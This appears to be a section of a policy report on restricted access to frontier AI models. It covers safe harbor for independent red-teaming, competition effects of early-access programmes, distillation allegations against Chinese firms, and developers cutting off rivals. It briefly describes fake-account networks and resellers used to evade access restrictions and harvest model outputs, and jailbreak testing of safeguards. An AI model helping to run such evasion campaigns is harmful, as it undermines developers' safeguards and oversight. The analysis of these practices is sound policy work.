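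It is less clear who should qualify as an outside evaluator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose using their access levels to define it, with the deepest access for models much more capable than earlier ones. That would help recognised institutes more than an academic whom no developer has invited.

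Uninvited researchers can test the public version, but they risk losing their accounts because trying a hundred jailbreaks to measure a safeguard looks much like trying to get past it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for a legal promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for such work. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, and researchers could appeal if a developer suspended an account by mistake.

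US law and policy only partly protect outside researchers who test AI models. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a model is biased or can provide information about weapons. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing technical protections.

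The promise not to suspend researchers' accounts would probably matter most, since a developer can suspend an account far more easily than it can sue. It would also be easier to offer than deeper access, because the researchers would be testing a model that the public can already use. The developer would still need to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as them. Registering tests in advance would help, as long as the developer couldn't refuse registration just because it expected an embarrassing result.

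## Effects on competition

When a developer restricts access to its best model, it chooses which companies can build on the model first, and some applicants are its competitors. Restricted access can affect competition between customers who get access early and those who have to wait, between the developer and customers who sell rival products, and between developers who restrict their models and those who don't.

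### Customers who get in first

Anthropic named mostly very large companies as launch partners for Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia and two major sellers of security software, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The Linux Foundation was the only non-profit. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so.

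Anthropic said it chose these organisations because they maintain infrastructure that billions of people depend on. Fixing a flaw in Windows does protect far more people than fixing one in a small company's product. But a developer that mainly wanted to please its investors and largest customers would have drawn up a similar list, so the list doesn't show which motive mattered more.

The commercial value of early access depends on what the partner sells. JPMorganChase gets safer software, but few people choose a bank for that reason. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so it can learn what the model does well before a smaller rival does and build a product the rival can't offer. Even a two-month lead could win a contract that lasts for years. Exclusion also put some organisations in an awkward position. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*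 mentions a report in April that the White House was encouraging banks to look for flaws with Mythos, which a bank could do only if Anthropic admitted it.

Anthropic's usage credits weaken the criticism that it favoured large firms. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Divided equally, the $100 million in credits would have given each of the first 50 or so organisations about $2 million, or about $500,000 each after the June expansion to roughly 200. That would pay for a lot of scanning by a small participant, but it doesn't help small companies that Anthropic hasn't admitted. The June expansion admitted some of those companies, and the release of Fable a week later gave everyone else a restricted version.

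OpenAI relied more on open applications. In April it expanded its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the company's principle of using "objective criteria and methods" so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify. OpenAI also offered free security scanning to open-source developers and had reached more than 1,000 projects. Open applications are less exposed to the charge of favouritism than an invitation list, but they apply mainly to the lower levels of access. OpenAI still released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a permissive model, first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

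*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the first users of Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI may have good security reasons for keeping the names private, since a list would tell attackers whose accounts to steal. But OpenAI also regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, and without the names, outsiders can't check whether it chose these users for their role in defence or for the business they might bring.

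### Bans on building competing models

OpenAI has prohibited customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms have been broader, prohibiting customers from using its services to build any competing product or service, which includes training a competing model.

A company that trains a general chatbot on Claude's answers is clearly competing with Anthropic, unlike a shop that uses Claude to answer customers' questions. A start-up that sells a code scanner is harder to classify, because it may have had no conflict with Anthropic when it signed up, but Anthropic now sells Claude Security. As developers add products, the same clause against competing can cover more of their customers.

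Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) opposes unauthorised distillation partly on safety grounds. It argues that a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that publishing such a model's weights would spread dangerous abilities beyond anyone's control. This is a reasonable concern about a developer that publishes powerful models without protection, but a general ban on competing models applies equally to a careful competitor with strong safeguards. Anthropic also makes the commercial objection that distillation lets rivals acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. The ban makes most sense as protection for an expensive investment, with some safety benefit in particular cases.

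### The distillation allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways around politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
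| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

These totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore had to look for links between accounts. It found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. It also matched technical details of requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Anthropic, resellers supplied much of the access through networks of fake accounts, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

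The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much each company gained. DeepSeek has said that it used about 800,000 examples to distil its own R1 model into smaller ones, so 150,000 exchanges could have helped it but are unlikely to account for most of its models' abilities. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are more significant. Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

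Asianet Newsable reported at the time that none of the three companies had officially responded. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. It told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security.

The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Kratsios cited information held by the US government. The public evidence was weaker. An analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, but a model can pick up that habit from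 the many Claude conversations posted online, without anyone deliberately distilling Claude.

The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* reports that Moonshot had issued no statement on the accusation. China's commerce ministry replied that the US had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). It also pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers also considered the evidence lacking.

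Given the timing, training on Fable 5's answers is unlikely to explain most of what K3 can do. The public could use Fable for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had less than three weeks of public access in which to collect answers. Moonshot could still have used them in the last stage of training, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a prepared company can start collecting within a day.

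The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic next accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's own. Anthropic counted 5,380 fake accounts and, in one case, nearly 300,000 forwarded requests. If this is true, Moonshot broke Anthropic's access rules and misled its own users. Forwarding requests doesn't by itself prove distillation, but Anthropic concluded that Moonshot later trained Kimi on the answers. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar conduct.

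In all these cases, the strongest complaint is breach of contract. A company that opens fake accounts from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service breaks Anthropic's terms, whatever it does with the answers. "Theft" is a less certain description, because developers' terms usually give customers the rights to the answers they receive.

Abilities obtained this way can also spread to companies that have broken no rules. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, Cursor may have benefited from them indirectly. Preventing distillation also burdens honest customers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often exploited those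 routes.

### When a rival loses access

Developers have also stopped supplying companies because of who owned them. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than a week's notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic had limited computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Neither reason concerned safety. The shortage may have been real, but Anthropic chose to cut off Windsurf because of its rivalry with OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored the tool's access to Claude.

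Two months later, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarks and safety evaluations. The clause it relied on exists to restrain competitors, so the contractual reason is hard to separate from rivalry. The exception for evaluations was sensible, because cutting off a competitor's safety researchers would not have protected anyone.

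SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November and would not provide future models such as Astra.

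OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives mainly contractual reasons. OpenAI could cancel the contract only within a limited period after a change of ownership. It didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it greater responsibility for how customers used Astra.

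Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), OpenAI's decision turned access to models into a competitive tool that would strengthen Codex.

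OpenAI's distrust had a factual basis that Anthropic's suspicion of Windsurf lacked. Its safety reason is less convincing. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. That would have given OpenAI a direct relationship with each developer, but the models' answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned.

The outcome also suggests that the contract terms mattered more than the models' danger. OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports a new agreement on 2 December, by which time SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build. The agreement includes Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, and sets tighter limits on how SpaceX may use the models and their answers. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access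 to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mainly won better protection or a better price. In either case, OpenAI used the threat of withdrawal to renegotiate with a competitor.

### The pressure not to restrict alone

A developer that restricts a model while its competitors release theirs freely may lose customers without making anyone safer, since attackers can use the competitors' models. A simple table shows the problem. The numbers are invented and stand for each company's profit, with A's first:

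| Illustrative payoffs | B restricts | B releases freely |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases freely** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restricts, A earns 4 by releasing freely and 3 by restricting. If B releases freely, A earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by restricting. A therefore does better by releasing freely whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had restricted.

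Now suppose that a company that releases freely also faces an expected cost from lawsuits, lost reputation or government action. If that cost is 2, A earns only 2 by releasing while B restricts, and loses 1 if both release. Restricting is now better for A whether B releases or restricts. With these numbers, the same is true for any cost above 1.

In spring 2026, OpenAI could have competed with Anthropic by offering wider access to its model. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI then restricted its own GPT-5.5-Cyber. *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reports that Altman promised the model to "critical cyber defenders" and that applicants had to describe their credentials and planned use.

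OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.5-Cyber was less of a reversal than it looked, because the company had already limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users on 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI also restricted only the permissive version of its model, arguing that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, whereas Anthropic withheld its strongest general model to give defenders a head start. Altman could therefore object to Anthropic's approach and still restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber without contradicting himself, but his criticism made Anthropic's caution sound less sincere than OpenAI's later conduct suggests it was.

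OpenAI's choice is some evidence that competition doesn't always push developers towards unrestricted release. The risk of releasing a hacking tool to everyone may have been too great, and a restricted product can still sell well to the security companies most interested in it. In the dispute over data retention, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its rule after OpenAI advertised a more lenient one. Storage rules affect every bank and law firm that uses a model, whereas few ordinary customers want to build exploits. Developers probably face the most pressure to relax a restriction when it inconveniences their most valuable customers.

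### What competition law asks

Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. In the United States, even a monopolist has to deal with a rival only in narrow circumstances, such as when it ended a profitable arrangement for no apparent reason except to harm that rival. In the EU, a dominant company may have to supply something if others can't compete without it, a refusal would eliminate effective competition, and the company has no objective justification for refusing.

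Cursor would have struggled to meet those conditions, since about 95% of its traffic didn't use OpenAI's models. A security company without access to Mythos Preview in April might have had a better argument, because no other available model could do quite the same work. But Anthropic could have cited the danger of misuse to justify withholding access. The security company's argument would also have weakened as competitors caught up, probably before a court could decide the case.

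Contract clauses against competing products can restrict competition more when many developers use them. If only one developer bans distillation (training a model on another model's answers), a new company can use another supplier. But if every leading developer has the same ban, the company can't train on answers from any of them without permission, even though no single contract excludes it from the market. EU law can consider the combined effect of similar contracts. The developers could reply that newcomers can still train on public data or open-weight models, as many do.

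Agreements among competitors get the closest scrutiny. Companies may usually develop a common technical standard if others can take part, nobody has to adopt it and they don't use it to fix prices. A shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is would fit this description if each developer still decided for itself how to respond. An agreement not to release models before a certain date would be much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. A joint decision to refuse a particular customer would also be much riskier.

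The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have exchanged information since April about attempts to copy their models, through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing the technical signs of a fake-account network is fairly easy to defend, but a shared blacklist of customers would be harder to justify, because a customer wrongly listed by one company would lose access to all of them.

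Competition authorities have so far paid more attention to investments and platforms than to restrictions on models. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned in a report that the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for AI developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about those developers. Britain's competition authority looked at the same partnerships and decided it had no grounds to investigate them as mergers. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a case over Meta's rules keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, which concerns access to a messaging service rather than to a model. None of these inquiries had to decide when safety justifies withholding a model from a competitor.

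### Making access fairer

Published criteria would help customers most if developers also published data on how they handled applications. Every three months, a developer could report how many applications it had received from organisations of different sizes, how many it had approved and how long applicants had waited. This would reveal any pattern of favouring large firms without naming customers. Anthropic's October rules provide detailed criteria, but not these figures.

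An equal-terms rule would give customers who meet the same conditions the same model on the same day at the same price. To protect competition, the rule would also have to cover the developer's own products. If Claude Security can use a new Mythos model three months before a competing scanner can, equal treatment among outside customers doesn't help the competitor much. Developers could reasonably make an exception for the small first group that tests a model, as long as the exception has an end date.

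Independent verification would address a conflict of interest in the current system. A testing firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access may have to show documents about its client work to Anthropic, which sells its own security product. An independent body could check these documents and tell Anthropic only whether the firm qualifies. It could also hear appeals against developers' decisions, with different staff reviewing its own decisions. If the largest developers controlled this body, it would be worse than the current system, because they could use it to shut a competitor out of every leading model.

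These measures wouldn't help a company that wants to train a competing model, because developers refuse competitors however trustworthy they are. Two US House committees proposed one solution in November. According to UA.News, their report recommended a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with government computing power and lawful access to advanced US models for training. Developers would have to agree to license their models' answers for this purpose, or Congress would have to require it.

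Fairer access also doesn't change the incentive to release models without restrictions. To remove that incentive, a government would have to impose similar safety duties on every developer that sells in its market. It could base these duties on how dangerous a model is instead of on company size, so that a start-up with a weak model wouldn't have to pay for the same audits as OpenAI. The law would still have little power over a foreign developer that publishes its models' weights and sells nothing in that country.
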